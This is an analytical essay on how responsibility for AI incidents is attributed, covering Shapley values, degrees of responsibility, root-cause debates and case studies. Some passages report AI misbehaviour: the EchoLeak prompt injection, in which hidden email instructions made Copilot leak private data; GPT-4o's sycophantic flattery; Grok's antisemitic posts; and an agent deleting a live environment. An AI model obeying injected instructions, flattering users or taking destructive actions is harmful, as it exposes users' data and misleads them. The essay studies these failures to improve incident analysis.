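Geneticists often responded to the problem by studying variation across a population, asking, for example, what proportion of the differences in height went with differences in genes. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on who is in the population. If everyone has the same version of a gene, none of the variation comes from it, however much it affects height. A survey of AI failures has the same weakness. If every company in the sample uses the same model, differences between companies can't come from the model, even if it was a cause of every failure.

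### Dividing a model's behaviour between data and algorithm

Yona and colleagues made an early attempt to divide responsibility this way for real machine-learning systems. They were responding to an argument about a program that sharpened pixelated photographs and turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Some people blamed unrepresentative training data. Others replied that no dataset is perfectly balanced and that a different training objective would have done better.

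Extended Shapley treats the learning algorithm as a contributor alongside each item of training data, and compares it with a baseline algorithm. To value the algorithm, one picks a size at random, draws a random subset of that size from the training data, trains both algorithms on it and records the difference in performance. The algorithm's value is the average difference.

In one experiment, Yona and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise gender from 1,000 photographs, of which 21 percent showed women and 5 percent showed Black people. The classifier was 22.9 points more accurate for white men than for Black women on a balanced test set. They attributed 22.1 of these points to the algorithm and 0.8 to the data.

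The apparent strength of this result against the algorithm depends heavily on the baseline, which was a hypothetical classifier with no gap between groups. The paper suggests one that always gives the same answer, but that would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, so a coin toss would fit better. According to a footnote, such a baseline has low accuracy, and the algorithm's share would probably shrink under a measure that also rewarded accuracy.

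Every subset of photographs in the calculation came from the same unbalanced collection, so most of the subsets were unbalanced too. The 0.8 points therefore measure the difference between having these photographs and having fewer of them. People who blame the data usually mean that a more representative collection would have produced a fairer model, but the experiment did not test such a collection.

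Another experiment in the same paper shows that a Shapley value can be a poor guide to practical decisions. In predicting ovarian cancer from health records, logistic regression was right 71.9 percent of the time and a random forest, a more complex method, 69.0 percent. Extended Shapley still gave the random forest a positive value relative to logistic regression, because the random forest did better when trained on smaller subsets of the data. A hospital using the random forest would have improved its predictions by switching to logistic regression, regardless of how the two methods compared on training sets it never used.

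Later work has moved from training data to the steps of an AI agent's run. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, estimates how often a run ends badly when some steps stay the same and the agent decides the others again. If a failure needs two bad steps, testing each one alone makes both look fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. Shapley values give each step half the responsibility. In an artificial test with a known answer, Shah's program gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps that caused the failure and roughly zero to a third step that didn't contribute. The total was very close to the correct value of 0.91.

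### Audita: gate, grade and replay

The most elaborate recent proposal, *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), uses degrees of responsibility. It describes a system for investigating harm caused by groups of AI agents and robots that send each other commands. The system examines each incident in three steps.

1. **Gate.** The program checks whether each command's intended effect actually happened and fed into the harm. It discards a command whose effect never arrived, which deals with preemption before any "what if" question comes up.
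2. **Grade.** It applies Halpern's modified definition to the remaining commands, and to required actions that nobody took. The grade is 1 divided by the number of factors in the cause plus the number held fixed to reveal it. Two commands that were each enough for the harm get 1/2 each. An agent's responsibility is its highest grade for any cause it took part in, so these numbers need not add up to 1 either.
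3. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without the proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.

The final report also states which duties each agent had and whether it broke them. It can therefore describe an agent that was a cause of the incident without breaking any duty, or one that broke a duty without affecting the outcome. Either case would be hard to express with one label.

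Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults and measured how far each method's responsibility scores were from the correct ones, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
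| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its rules about duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

A solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 56 of 57 failures in the first set of problems, 43 of 47 in the second and 39 of 41 in the third, or about 95 percent overall. The researchers had expected few of the failures to have joint causes. The solver made the mistake, and the aggregator didn't carry out a duty that would have stopped it. A label that names only the solver therefore leaves out a co-cause almost every time. The missing review in the Kiro case has much the same role as the aggregator.

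This finding depends on the decision to give the aggregator that duty. When Du and Chen changed only the duties and kept the causal facts fixed, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 percent of cases. The "correct" scores in the table follow their own standard, which counts duties, so the table partly measures each method's agreement with that standard. Without its rules about duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time and clearly worse than Shapley values. Shapley values also had a lower error than the full system (0.041 against 0.111) when the agents ran on the smallest of the three models tested.

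A second test used simulated factory and warehouse accidents, with structures based on 42 public records of robot accidents. Audita made no errors in the five main types of case, including overdetermination, preemption and omission. Since the right answers came from the same kind of causal analysis, the result mainly shows that the program applies its definition correctly.

Language models named a culprit in all 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita never named one in these cases. People who fill in a form with a compulsory "cause" field may feel pressured to name a culprit too.

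All of this evidence comes from simulations and injected faults. Audita also needs a system it can rerun. On 184 ordinary logs, where it could not rerun the system, it identified the right agent 40.8 percent of the time, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 percent for language models given the same task.

### Choices of baseline and model

Critics can object that a figure such as 0.5 looks like a measurement but depends on choices the reader never sees. In the error-rate example, the figure depends heavily on how high an error rate counts as an incident. Somebody has to choose that threshold because a degree of responsibility needs an outcome that either happened or didn't.

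| An incident is an error rate above | Data change | Algorithm change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the threshold is 10 percent, both changes were necessary to cross it, while at 3 percent either would have been enough. At 4.5 percent, the new algorithm is enough on its own but the new data is not, so the data change is not a cause. A company that wanted to clear its data team could therefore choose a threshold of 4.5 percent.

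Shapley values avoid the threshold but depend on how the modeller divides up the factors. When all three conditions were needed for the Kiro outage, the agent's share was 1/3. If the excess permissions and the missing review count as one factor, "access controls", the agent's share rises to 1/2. If the agent's decision counts as three separate bad steps, all of them necessary, its share is 3/5. Someone could therefore choose the division that best supports their argument. The agent's degree of responsibility, by contrast, is 1 in all three versions. Du and Chen also prove that their grades don't change when an agent splits its output into more messages.

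Degrees of responsibility can change with the description in other ways. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers an election in which one person controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If each has to cast all their votes together, the second person is not a cause of the victory and has a degree of responsibility of 0. If they may split their votes, the second person's degree is 1/2, even though neither person actually split them, because the result would depend on those three votes if the other eight had split four and four.

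Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions versions in which responsibility falls faster as k grows, or in which some variables carry more weight. Chockler and Halpern describe a case where weights don't help. A porch that can hold 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They want the first person to be more responsible, but removing either load would have kept the porch up, so their weighted formula still gives both people a responsibility of 1.

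Halpern answers the general objection as he and Pearl did for causes, by saying that the choice of model is the right thing to argue about. Single labels also depend on choices of baseline and model. "User error, not AI" rests on an unstated comparison with an event in which the permissions were correct. Someone who calculates a number at least has to write down the factors, alternatives and outcome first, and a critic can change one of them and recalculate. Du and Chen accept a similar obligation when they say that a verdict must come with the duties it assumes.

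This is a good answer for an engineering team that publishes its model or, better still, the four error rates. It is much weaker for a database that stores only the final figure, because a figure of 0.5 without its model is no easier to check than the label "algorithm", though it looks more exact. For most public incidents, outsiders couldn't fill in the table. Nobody outside Amazon can rerun the December change with narrower permissions, so a published share for Kiro would mostly reflect the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

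## The view that complex systems have no root cause

A degree of responsibility or a Shapley value covers only the factors that someone listed. Many safety researchers think the list is the bigger problem, because the point at which investigators stop looking for causes often has little to do with the accident. Some conclude that accidents in complex systems have no root cause, and a few suggest that investigators should not look for causes at all.

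### Where investigators stop

Every cause has causes of its own, so an investigator working backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere. In 1990 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described the "stop rules" that determine where. Investigators seldom state these rules, but they stop when they reach something familiar that would explain the accident and has a known remedy.

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Leveson, gives two other reasons for stopping: the information runs out, or going further would embarrass the organisation. Leveson also cites Rasmussen's explanation that investigators so often name an operator because it is hard to trace causes "through" a person. Investigators can usually find out why a pipe corroded, but establishing why somebody didn't look at a gauge is much harder. Neural networks may create the same difficulty. An investigator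 who can't find out why a model produced an output may stop there and record the cause as "algorithm".

Leveson cites a 1994 incident in which US fighter jets shot down US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official report noted that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the area, which made them look partly at fault. According to an independent account that goes one step further back, the pilots were following orders, because their commander had exempted helicopters from that requirement in order to reduce a different risk.

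### Several faults, none of them enough

*How Complex Systems Fail*, by the physician Cook, is the best-known short case against root causes. Cook argues that hospitals, power plants and transport systems have so many layers of defence that one fault is rarely enough to cause a catastrophe. Several small faults have to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone. Cook concludes that naming a root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific.

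In Cook's view, complex systems always contain flaws, and the set of flaws keeps changing as people repair things, leave their jobs or introduce new technology. The same combination of flaws is therefore unlikely to recur. A remedy aimed at the last event before an accident does little good, and it may do harm by making the system more complicated.

The public account of the Kiro outage fits this description well, since the deletion, the broad permissions and the missing review were apparently all needed to cause it. But a factor can be insufficient on its own and still be the root cause. The short circuit in Mackie's house fire wouldn't have started the fire without flammable material nearby, yet people reasonably say it caused the fire.

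The short circuit stands out in the house fire because most of the other conditions were normal. Cook adds that in a well-defended system, several of the conditions are faults that somebody should have fixed. Selecting the most abnormal cause then tends to end in a tie, as it did for the shop with both an outdated page and a missing check.

Cook's claim that each fault is necessary is too strong. If two safeguards were missing and the absence of either one would have let the deletion through, neither absence was necessary. Leveson's account of the 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, supports this objection. Water got into a tank of toxic liquid, and the resulting gas killed at least 2,000 people. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe, which nobody had sealed off with the required safety disk. But the plant had also turned off the tank's refrigeration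 to save money and raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, and much of its protective equipment was out of service or too small. Leveson argues that if the disk had been in place that day, something else would have triggered an accident. So a disaster at the plant didn't depend on the missing disk, though the leak that night may have.

### Accidents without a broken part

Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr go further than Cook in *The complexity of failure* (2011). They criticise what they call a Newtonian view of accidents. On this view, a system fails because a part fails, every effect has a cause of matching size, careful people could have foreseen the harm, and a good enough investigation could establish the one true account of what happened. They cite an analysis of US aviation accidents investigated between 1999 and 2006. Investigators attributed 96 percent of these accidents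 largely to the flight crew, and in 81 percent people were the only reported cause.

Dekker and colleagues distinguish complicated systems from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated, but engineers can take it apart and describe how it works. It becomes part of a complex system once tired crews from different cultures fly it under many sets of rules. A complex system's behaviour comes from interactions among its parts, and nobody inside it can see the whole.

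Their example is a jet that tried to take off from a closed runway in Taipei. A taxiway light had burnt out, and an investigator could stop there. But Taiwan was outside the United Nations because of its history with China, so the international rules for airport lighting did not formally apply to it. An investigator could therefore trace the failed light back to the Chinese civil war.

They also argue that investigators can't fully reconstruct the past of a complex system, because it has changed by the time anyone studies it. Choosing which events to include is then "an act of construction". They suggest that investigations might stop looking for causes and instead collect accounts from people in different positions, even where the accounts conflict. They recommend gathering as much information as possible, not expecting one true story, considering what each finding might lead to, and keeping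 every conclusion open to revision. They deny that this makes all accounts equally good, but offer no procedure for deciding which is correct.

### Leveson's model of failed control

Leveson offers investigators a more definite method. In her model, safety depends on constraints, such as "this chemical must not touch water". Physical devices, operators, managers and regulators all help enforce them. An accident happens when enforcement is inadequate, which is possible even if no component breaks. To explain the accident, an investigator must find out why the constraints weren't adequately enforced.

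Her method for doing this is called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on STAMP, where STAMP is the name of the model. She demonstrates it on a fictional chemical plant where water gets into a storage tank, a runaway reaction follows and a toxic cloud kills more than 400 people. The analysis has nine parts, which investigators need not complete in order:

1. Identify the system and the hazard. The plant's hazard is an uncontrolled release of toxic chemicals. The local public health system has a related hazard, which is public exposure to them.
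2. State the safety constraints. For example, the plant must keep its chemicals under control at all times and warn people if any escape.
3. Map who is responsible for enforcing each constraint, what means they have and what feedback they receive.
4. List the events just before the loss. There are 26 here, starting with rain getting into the tank.
5. Find out why the physical controls failed. Some gauges were missing or broken, a relief valve jammed and the relief lines were too small.
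6. Move up level by level, asking why each one allowed the poor control below it. Either nobody had the responsibility or somebody did not carry it out adequately. For each human decision, record what the person knew, what they didn't know, what pressures they faced and how they thought the process worked.
7. Look for failures of communication and coordination.
8. Look for changes that weakened the controls over time.
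9. Make recommendations.

For the Kiro outage, an analyst might start from the constraint that nobody should delete a live environment without an independent check. Working up from the deletion, the analyst would ask what permissions the engineer believed the role had, why the normal approval rule didn't cover changes made through the tool, and who decided that an agent should inherit its operator's access. The analyst would also consider Amazon's target for using the tool as a possible pressure. The analyst could investigate all of this without choosing between "user error" and "AI".

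*Applications of CAST to AI Incidents* (SEI, 2025), a slide presentation from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, suggests using CAST on cases from the AI Incident Database. The main obstacle is evidence, because news reports rarely describe what an engineer knew or how a company divided responsibility. Investigators inside the organisation have better access to this evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tested CAST with its own staff and reported that they found causes that teams using traditional methods had overlooked (NRC, 2021). The result is encouraging, but a method designed to look in more places should find more causes, and the result does not show that acting on them prevents accidents.

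### Three different claims

"There is no root cause" can mean that an accident has several causes, that the choice among them is arbitrary, or that causation is the wrong concept. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Almost nobody disputes that accidents have several causes. Mill and Lewis said this of events in general, and the NTSB lists contributing factors. If a root cause has to be sufficient by itself, accidents like those Cook describes have no root cause.

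The claim that the choice is arbitrary needs more care. Leveson discusses the 1995 crash of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia. The pilot meant to steer towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer, but "R" stood for another beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven possible explanations:

- The pilot didn't verify the effect of the change of course.
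- The captain skipped the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo.
- The computer didn't show that the beacon it had selected wasn't the nearest one with that code.
- The airline's training didn't cover duplicate codes.
- The company that supplied the charts and navigation data hadn't told airlines about the differences between them.
- No single international standard covered such databases.

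All seven could be true together, and Leveson thinks investigators need all of them to prevent another such crash. The accident therefore doesn't determine which cause to put first, though it does limit what can count as a cause. If the pilot had typed the right code and crashed anyway, the mismatch between the chart and the computer would not belong on the list.

Stop rules are also not entirely arbitrary, because some suit an investigation's purpose better than others. Stopping at the first thing that someone can fix is sensible if the investigator wants to prevent a repeat. NASA used roughly this rule in a draft procedure that Leveson quotes, which defined a root cause as the first action or omission in the causal chain that policy, practice or individual adherence to procedure could have controlled. Stopping because the next step would embarrass a contractor is a bad rule for almost any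 purpose other than protecting the contractor. Readers can tell which rule an investigator used only if the investigator states it.

Dekker and colleagues come closest to claiming that causation is the wrong concept. Leveson does not go that far. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that the assumptions behind older safety tools are "no longer complete" and that engineers need to expand them. She still looks for causes, but well beyond the last few events before an accident.

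### Hopkins's defence of layered barriers

Leveson and Dekker criticise the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, a system's defences are like slices of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes come from mistakes by people on the front line and from "latent conditions", such as poor management decisions, which may have existed for years.

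In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) argues that both critics misread Reason's model. Leveson compared it to a row of falling dominoes, in which one failure leads to the next. Hopkins answers that a falling domino is enough to topple the next, whereas in Reason's model the failure of one barrier normally leaves the next one working. Each barrier failure is a but-for cause of the accident, and none is enough by itself to produce it. Reason also doesn't assume a single root cause, and he traces front-line mistakes back to the organisation. Hopkins doesn't object to Leveson's own approach, which he finds very similar to Reason's.

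Hopkins's reply to Dekker matters more for AI incidents. Dekker argues that investigators can't identify a set of causes that would have let anyone predict an accident in a complex system. Hopkins accepts this but denies that prevention requires prediction. In his view, an investigator only needs to find conditions without which the accident would not have happened, and help somebody change them. Since there are endlessly many such conditions, Hopkins would concentrate on those that someone can control, much as Collingwood did.

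Hopkins also rejects Dekker's use of Newton. The third law of motion concerns forces and doesn't imply that a large effect needs a large cause. A light pull on a trigger can kill someone, and the pull is still a cause of the death. Hopkins agrees that hindsight can be unfair when the aim is to blame people, but he considers it an advantage when the aim is prevention, because it reveals what nobody knew at the time.

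Hopkins wrote the essay for a volume honouring Reason, and it responds to a later book by Dekker rather than the 2011 paper. But his reply also applies to most of the paper, which makes similar claims about Newton and prediction. The paper's point that tiny changes can have huge effects supports Hopkins. If a tiny change made a huge difference, things would have gone differently without it, so it is a but-for cause.

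Barriers are a less natural way to describe accidents in which everyone seems to have behaved normally. Dekker and colleagues cite Scott Snook's study of the helicopter shootdown, in which he looked for culprits and ended up asking what explains such an event "if no one did anything wrong". They conclude that bad effects can happen without causes, but a better conclusion is that they can happen without *faults*. In the shop example, nobody was at fault if old pages were normal and nobody expected a check, but the customer's loss still depended on both the old page and the missing check.

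Dekker and colleagues are right that the system an investigator examines is no longer quite the system that failed, and that much of what shaped a decision was never written down. Both facts make it harder to know whether a particular change would have prevented the accident, a practical difficulty that Hopkins doesn't remove. These facts give investigators good reason to doubt individual causal claims and to record that doubt.

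### Why-Because Analysis

Computer scientist Peter Ladkin's *Root Cause Analysis* (2012) sets out Why-Because Analysis, a method that accepts many causes for an accident but applies a strict test to each. The method produces a graph of the causes. Investigators use it mainly for rail and air accidents, and the graph for a commercial aviation accident typically has 30 to 120 boxes.

The analyst collects facts, chooses the event to explain and looks for its immediate causes. If a candidate passes the Counterfactual Test, which is Lewis's version of the but-for test, the analyst draws an arrow from it to the event. The analyst then repeats the process for each cause.

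A further check, the Causal Completeness Test, guards against stopping too soon. The analyst supposes that the event did not happen and asks whether at least one of its listed causes would then have been absent. If not, the list is incomplete, and the analyst has to find another fact or add an assumption and label it as one.

In the simplest model of the Kiro outage, the agent's choice, the excess permissions and the missing review all pass the Counterfactual Test. If an analyst lists only the first two, the list fails the completeness test because a reviewer could have prevented the outage even with both in place, so the analyst has to keep looking. A record containing only "misconfigured access controls" would fail for the same reason.

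Ladkin keeps the term "root cause" but defines it relative to an explicit stopping rule. A root cause is a necessary factor with no earlier cause in the causal graph once the analyst applies the rule. A graph can therefore have several root causes, and a different rule can give different ones. Ladkin calls the results "demonstrably objective", but only relative to the rule.

Like the but-for test, the method has trouble with the model in which either missing safeguard was enough, since neither one passes. The completeness test would at least show that the list of causes was incomplete, and the analyst could add a single box for "at least one safeguard was missing", which does pass. Ladkin also notes that little constrains which facts an analyst starts with, and that the method gives limited help in choosing remedies because it doesn't sort causes into technical, human or organisational ones.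 But it answers the suggestion that complexity makes causal analysis impossible, because a graph with 100 boxes can describe a complicated accident and each arrow is a claim that somebody can challenge.

### Factors to record for AI incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose recording three kinds of factor for incidents involving AI agents. They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the problem and Microsoft fixed it.

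| Kind of factor | What it covers | In EchoLeak | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | The software did not filter out the malicious input or block the harmful output | Documentation of the defences and a log of changes to them |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | An attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | The email and the agent's other inputs |
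| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning and its outputs |

"Cognitive" describes behaviour here and doesn't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. The two possibilities in the last row would need different fixes, and public information isn't enough to tell them apart. The agent's written reasoning might show which is right, although Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its output.

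They want incident reports to give the exact version of the system, the tools it used, and logs with sensitive details removed. Developers should keep the complete logs for investigators, along with records of what the agent tried to do with each tool and how it got access. Those last two records would clear up much of what remains unclear about Kiro.

The three kinds of factor sometimes overlap. A reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever category best helps someone find a fix. That is good advice for prevention but would be a poor rule for statistics, because two analysts with different fixes in mind would count the same factor differently. The scheme also keeps the idea of a causal chain, in which system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error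 and the error leads to the incident. Leveson and Dekker both distrust that idea.

In medicine, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the meetings at which surgeons review cases that went badly. It proposes "tool-in-loop attribution", which follows a case from the patient's information through the AI's output and the clinician's reading of it to the treatment, to find where risk entered or spread. The paper rejects the choice between blaming the AI system and blaming the clinician.

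The clinician who reports a case records the prompt, the output, what a safe output would have been, and the actual or possible harm. Investigators add technical details if they can get them. If the logs are missing, they record that too, since it may be a weakness that the hospital should correct. Reviewers then classify the case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care, and the corrective action, and they name someone responsible for it.

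One of the paper's five illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug that is dangerous if a patient takes a weekly dose every day. The trigger is an incomplete medication history together with a pill bottle whose instructions give a daily dose. The mechanism is that the AI relies on the bottle and does not detect the danger. The effect is an unsafe recommendation, which could seriously harm the patient if the clinician accepts it. The corrective actions include an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of risky refills. An editor limited to one label would have to choose among "data", "algorithm" and "oversight", and each would leave out part of the case.

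Two raters agreed on all 20 classifications of the five cases. However, their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and short written cases leave out most of the uncertainty of a real review. The result shows that the form is usable but provides little evidence about whether other hospitals would fill it in the same way.

### When no single step was decisive

Researchers who study failed runs of AI agents often look for the decisive step, the earliest one that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Some incidents may have no such step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. This diffuse causation becomes more likely as agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, warns that such interactions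 can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

Suppose 100 companies each have a purchasing agent that checks a shared supplier database when prices change. The database can handle 60 queries a second. One day all 100 agents send a query in the same second, and the database crashes. Each query is sensible on its own. Removing any one would still leave 99, which is more than the database can handle, so no single query is a but-for cause of the crash, and correcting a single step would not have prevented it.

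The crash still had causes. Under Halpern's modified definition, any group of 40 queries is a cause, because removing 40 would have prevented the crash and removing 39 would not. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, each query has a degree of responsibility of 1/40. If the database had no limit on queries, the missing limit was a but-for cause on its own, since a limit of 60 a second would have kept the database running. An investigator who followed Leveson and looked for a missing control would find something to fix, even though none of the agents' actions was decisive.

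It may be harder to establish who was responsible for the control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations share rules, and open environments with no central authority. Their framework is mainly meant to help people plan and govern deployments, but an investigator could use it to record which organisations' agents took part, what rules bound all of them and who could have imposed a limit. If one company ran all 100 agents and the database, "deployment" would be a reasonable label. In an open environment, nobody may have had the authority to set a limit for every agent, and the investigator should record that gap instead of naming whichever agent sent the last query.

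## When data, algorithm, deployment or oversight is a determinate answer

As the database crash showed, a one-word label can be right for one incident and arbitrary for another that looks similar. A label is determinate if the facts and a clearly stated question leave only one correct answer.

### Three sources of doubt

People may label an incident differently because they lack the facts. An incident that looks like "the model gave a wrong answer" may involve a chatbot that invented a court case, one that relied on an outdated copy of a regulation, or one whose behaviour changed after its supplier updated the model. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that each of these needs a different remedy.

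Even the company that runs a system may be unable to confirm what caused a fault. In September 2025 Anthropic traced several weeks of poor answers from its Claude models to three bugs in the systems that run the models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) reports that one bug probably affected some requests to the Sonnet 4 model, but engineers could not reproduce it there and reversed the suspected change as a precaution. Reproducing the bug would have removed most of the doubt about whether it affected Sonnet 4.

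In other cases people have the facts but haven't fully specified the question. Another of Anthropic's bugs sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. From August 5 it affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers changed how they spread traffic across servers, and the share peaked at 16 percent on August 31. The routing bug explains why any requests went to the wrong servers, but an explanation of why so many did on August 31 has to include the traffic change. Further investigation of the servers couldn't reveal which of these two things someone meant to ask about. A question is also incomplete when a norm is missing, as when nobody had decided whether the shop's staff were supposed to check the chatbot's answers.

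Factors can also interact so that no single answer exists. Most of the 13-point rise in the error rate appeared only when the new data and the new algorithm were both in place, and more tests could not divide that part of the rise between them.

More evidence therefore helps only where facts are missing. If the question is unfinished, investigators need to specify a contrast or a norm, and if two factors interacted, they need to record both. They still need evidence to tell which problem they have. Investigators who mistake an interaction for a gap in the facts may keep collecting logs in search of a single cause that doesn't exist, while those who call every unexplained failure "complex" may give up shortly before they would have found the faulty setting.

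### Five conditions for a single label

The following list is a synthesis of ideas about contrasts, but-for causes and interaction, and no author discussed so far proposes all of it. One label is determinate if these conditions hold:

1. The record states the contrast and any rule that defines what should have happened.
2. Changing the named factor alone, to match the comparison case, would have removed the failure.
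3. No comparable change to a factor under another label would have removed it.
4. The result holds under small changes of circumstance, such as a reworded request or a different server.
5. The factor fits only one of the labels.

A change is "comparable" if it restores something that differed from the comparison case. If an investigator compares a system with the same system a day earlier, only things that have changed since then are candidates for the cause. Switching the system off would have prevented almost any AI incident, but that doesn't make every incident a deployment failure.

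This explains why failures that start with a software update often have clear answers. If engineers change one setting, the system breaks, and restoring the setting repairs it, they have a stated contrast, a factor that passes, and no rival. But a before-and-after comparison always points to the latest change, even when that change exposed an older flaw.

An invented example meets the conditions more fully than the 13-point rise. Suppose an error rate was 2 percent with the old data and algorithm, 14 percent with only the new data, 3 percent with only the new algorithm, and 15 percent with both. If any rate above 10 percent counts as an incident, restoring the old data would prevent it, but restoring the old algorithm would not. The answer is "data", and it is the same for any threshold between 3 and 14 percent.

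The condition about rivals applies to labels, not individual factors. If two bad settings were both necessary for a failure, neither is the only cause, but "deployment" is still a determinate label because both settings fall under it. That label is enough for a researcher counting incidents by type, but an engineer also needs to know which setting to change.

### Why oversight nearly always passes

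"Oversight" passes the but-for test in most incidents because it refers to the people and procedures that should catch errors from any source. For almost any error that takes time to do harm, one can imagine a check that would have stopped it. If "adequate oversight" just means oversight that would have caught the error, the claim that adequate oversight would have prevented the harm is true by definition.

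The label "oversight" rarely rules out another label. Oversight prevents harm only when there is a failure to catch, so a harmful lapse in oversight normally follows some other failure. In the Tempe crash, the operator's inattention mattered because the car's software had not recognised the pedestrian.

Bajaj's figures suggest how often the label is available. In 53 percent of 36 incidents that others could verify from public sources, the monitoring and evaluation in place did not reveal the failure. An editor could enter "oversight" for every one of those, next to whatever else went wrong. (Bajaj drew the incidents from sources such as court documents and company post-mortems, so the share among all AI failures could be quite different.)

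Bajaj also distinguishes failures that a known kind of monitor would have revealed, if someone had installed it, from failures that no available signal could reveal. "Oversight" should be the wrong answer for the second kind, but it is hard to be sure that a failure is of that kind. One of Bajaj's examples is a mistake in a widely used open-source library for training models. It corrupted the training updates while all the usual measurements looked normal, and Bajaj concludes that no monitoring during training could have revealed it. A contributor nevertheless found it by comparing the code with another developer's published specification, which somebody could have done earlier.

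The label "oversight" is informative when it identifies a particular check, the person or program responsible for it, and the evidence that it would have worked. It can even be the only right answer when the question is why one case caused harm and similar cases did not. Suppose an engineering team makes ten dangerous changes in a year. Reviewers stop nine of them, but the tenth goes through without review and causes harm. The missing review explains why only the tenth did harm, because all ten changes were dangerous.

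### OpenAI's sycophancy update

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published account of what went wrong probably doesn't support a single label for the cause.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

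The natural comparison is with the previous version, which OpenAI restored to deal with the problem. This supports naming the update as a whole as the cause. But OpenAI described no test that left out one change and kept the rest, and it wrote only that each "may have played a part". The available evidence therefore doesn't show what each change contributed, and the changes probably also interacted. Retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, could confirm the interaction but wouldn't reduce it to a single cause.

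Even if the ratings had caused all the damage, the label would still be unclear, because the ratings are data but the decision to reward the model for earning them is part of the training method.

There is also a good case for "oversight". OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the formal tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". Someone who asks why OpenAI released this model when it could have held it back is taking the model's behaviour as given, so "oversight" is a fairly determinate answer to their question.

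### xAI and the code upstream of Grok

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok ..." and that this was "independent of the underlying language model".

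The update was active for 16 hours and brought old instructions back into use. xAI, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said it found the harmful ones through ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. It identified three passages instructing Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI reported that these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

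"Deployment" works well as a label when comparing the system before and after the update. The behaviour followed the update, and xAI's experiments pointed to the instructions that the update had added. It is unclear from the quoted statement whether removing one passage was enough or all three had to be removed, but the label is the same either way because all three are instructions.

Removing the instructions while keeping the same model can show that the instructions mattered, but it can't support the claim that the language model had nothing to do with the incident. To test that claim, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to a different model. If that model's posts had stayed civil, Grok's own model would also have been a but-for cause.

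There is some reason to suspect that the upstream code was not the only thing that needed fixing. In a July 12 post quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk wrote that he had spent hours on the system prompt, a chatbot's standing instructions, but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was describing the general difficulty of steering Grok between political extremes, not reporting a finding about July 8. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also concluded that Grok's training, its instructions and the material it draws on had probably all contributed.

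"Deployment" is a good answer to why Grok began praising Hitler on July 8 and not a week earlier, but a much weaker answer to why a chatbot with its instructions ended up doing so.

### Anthropic's three overlapping bugs

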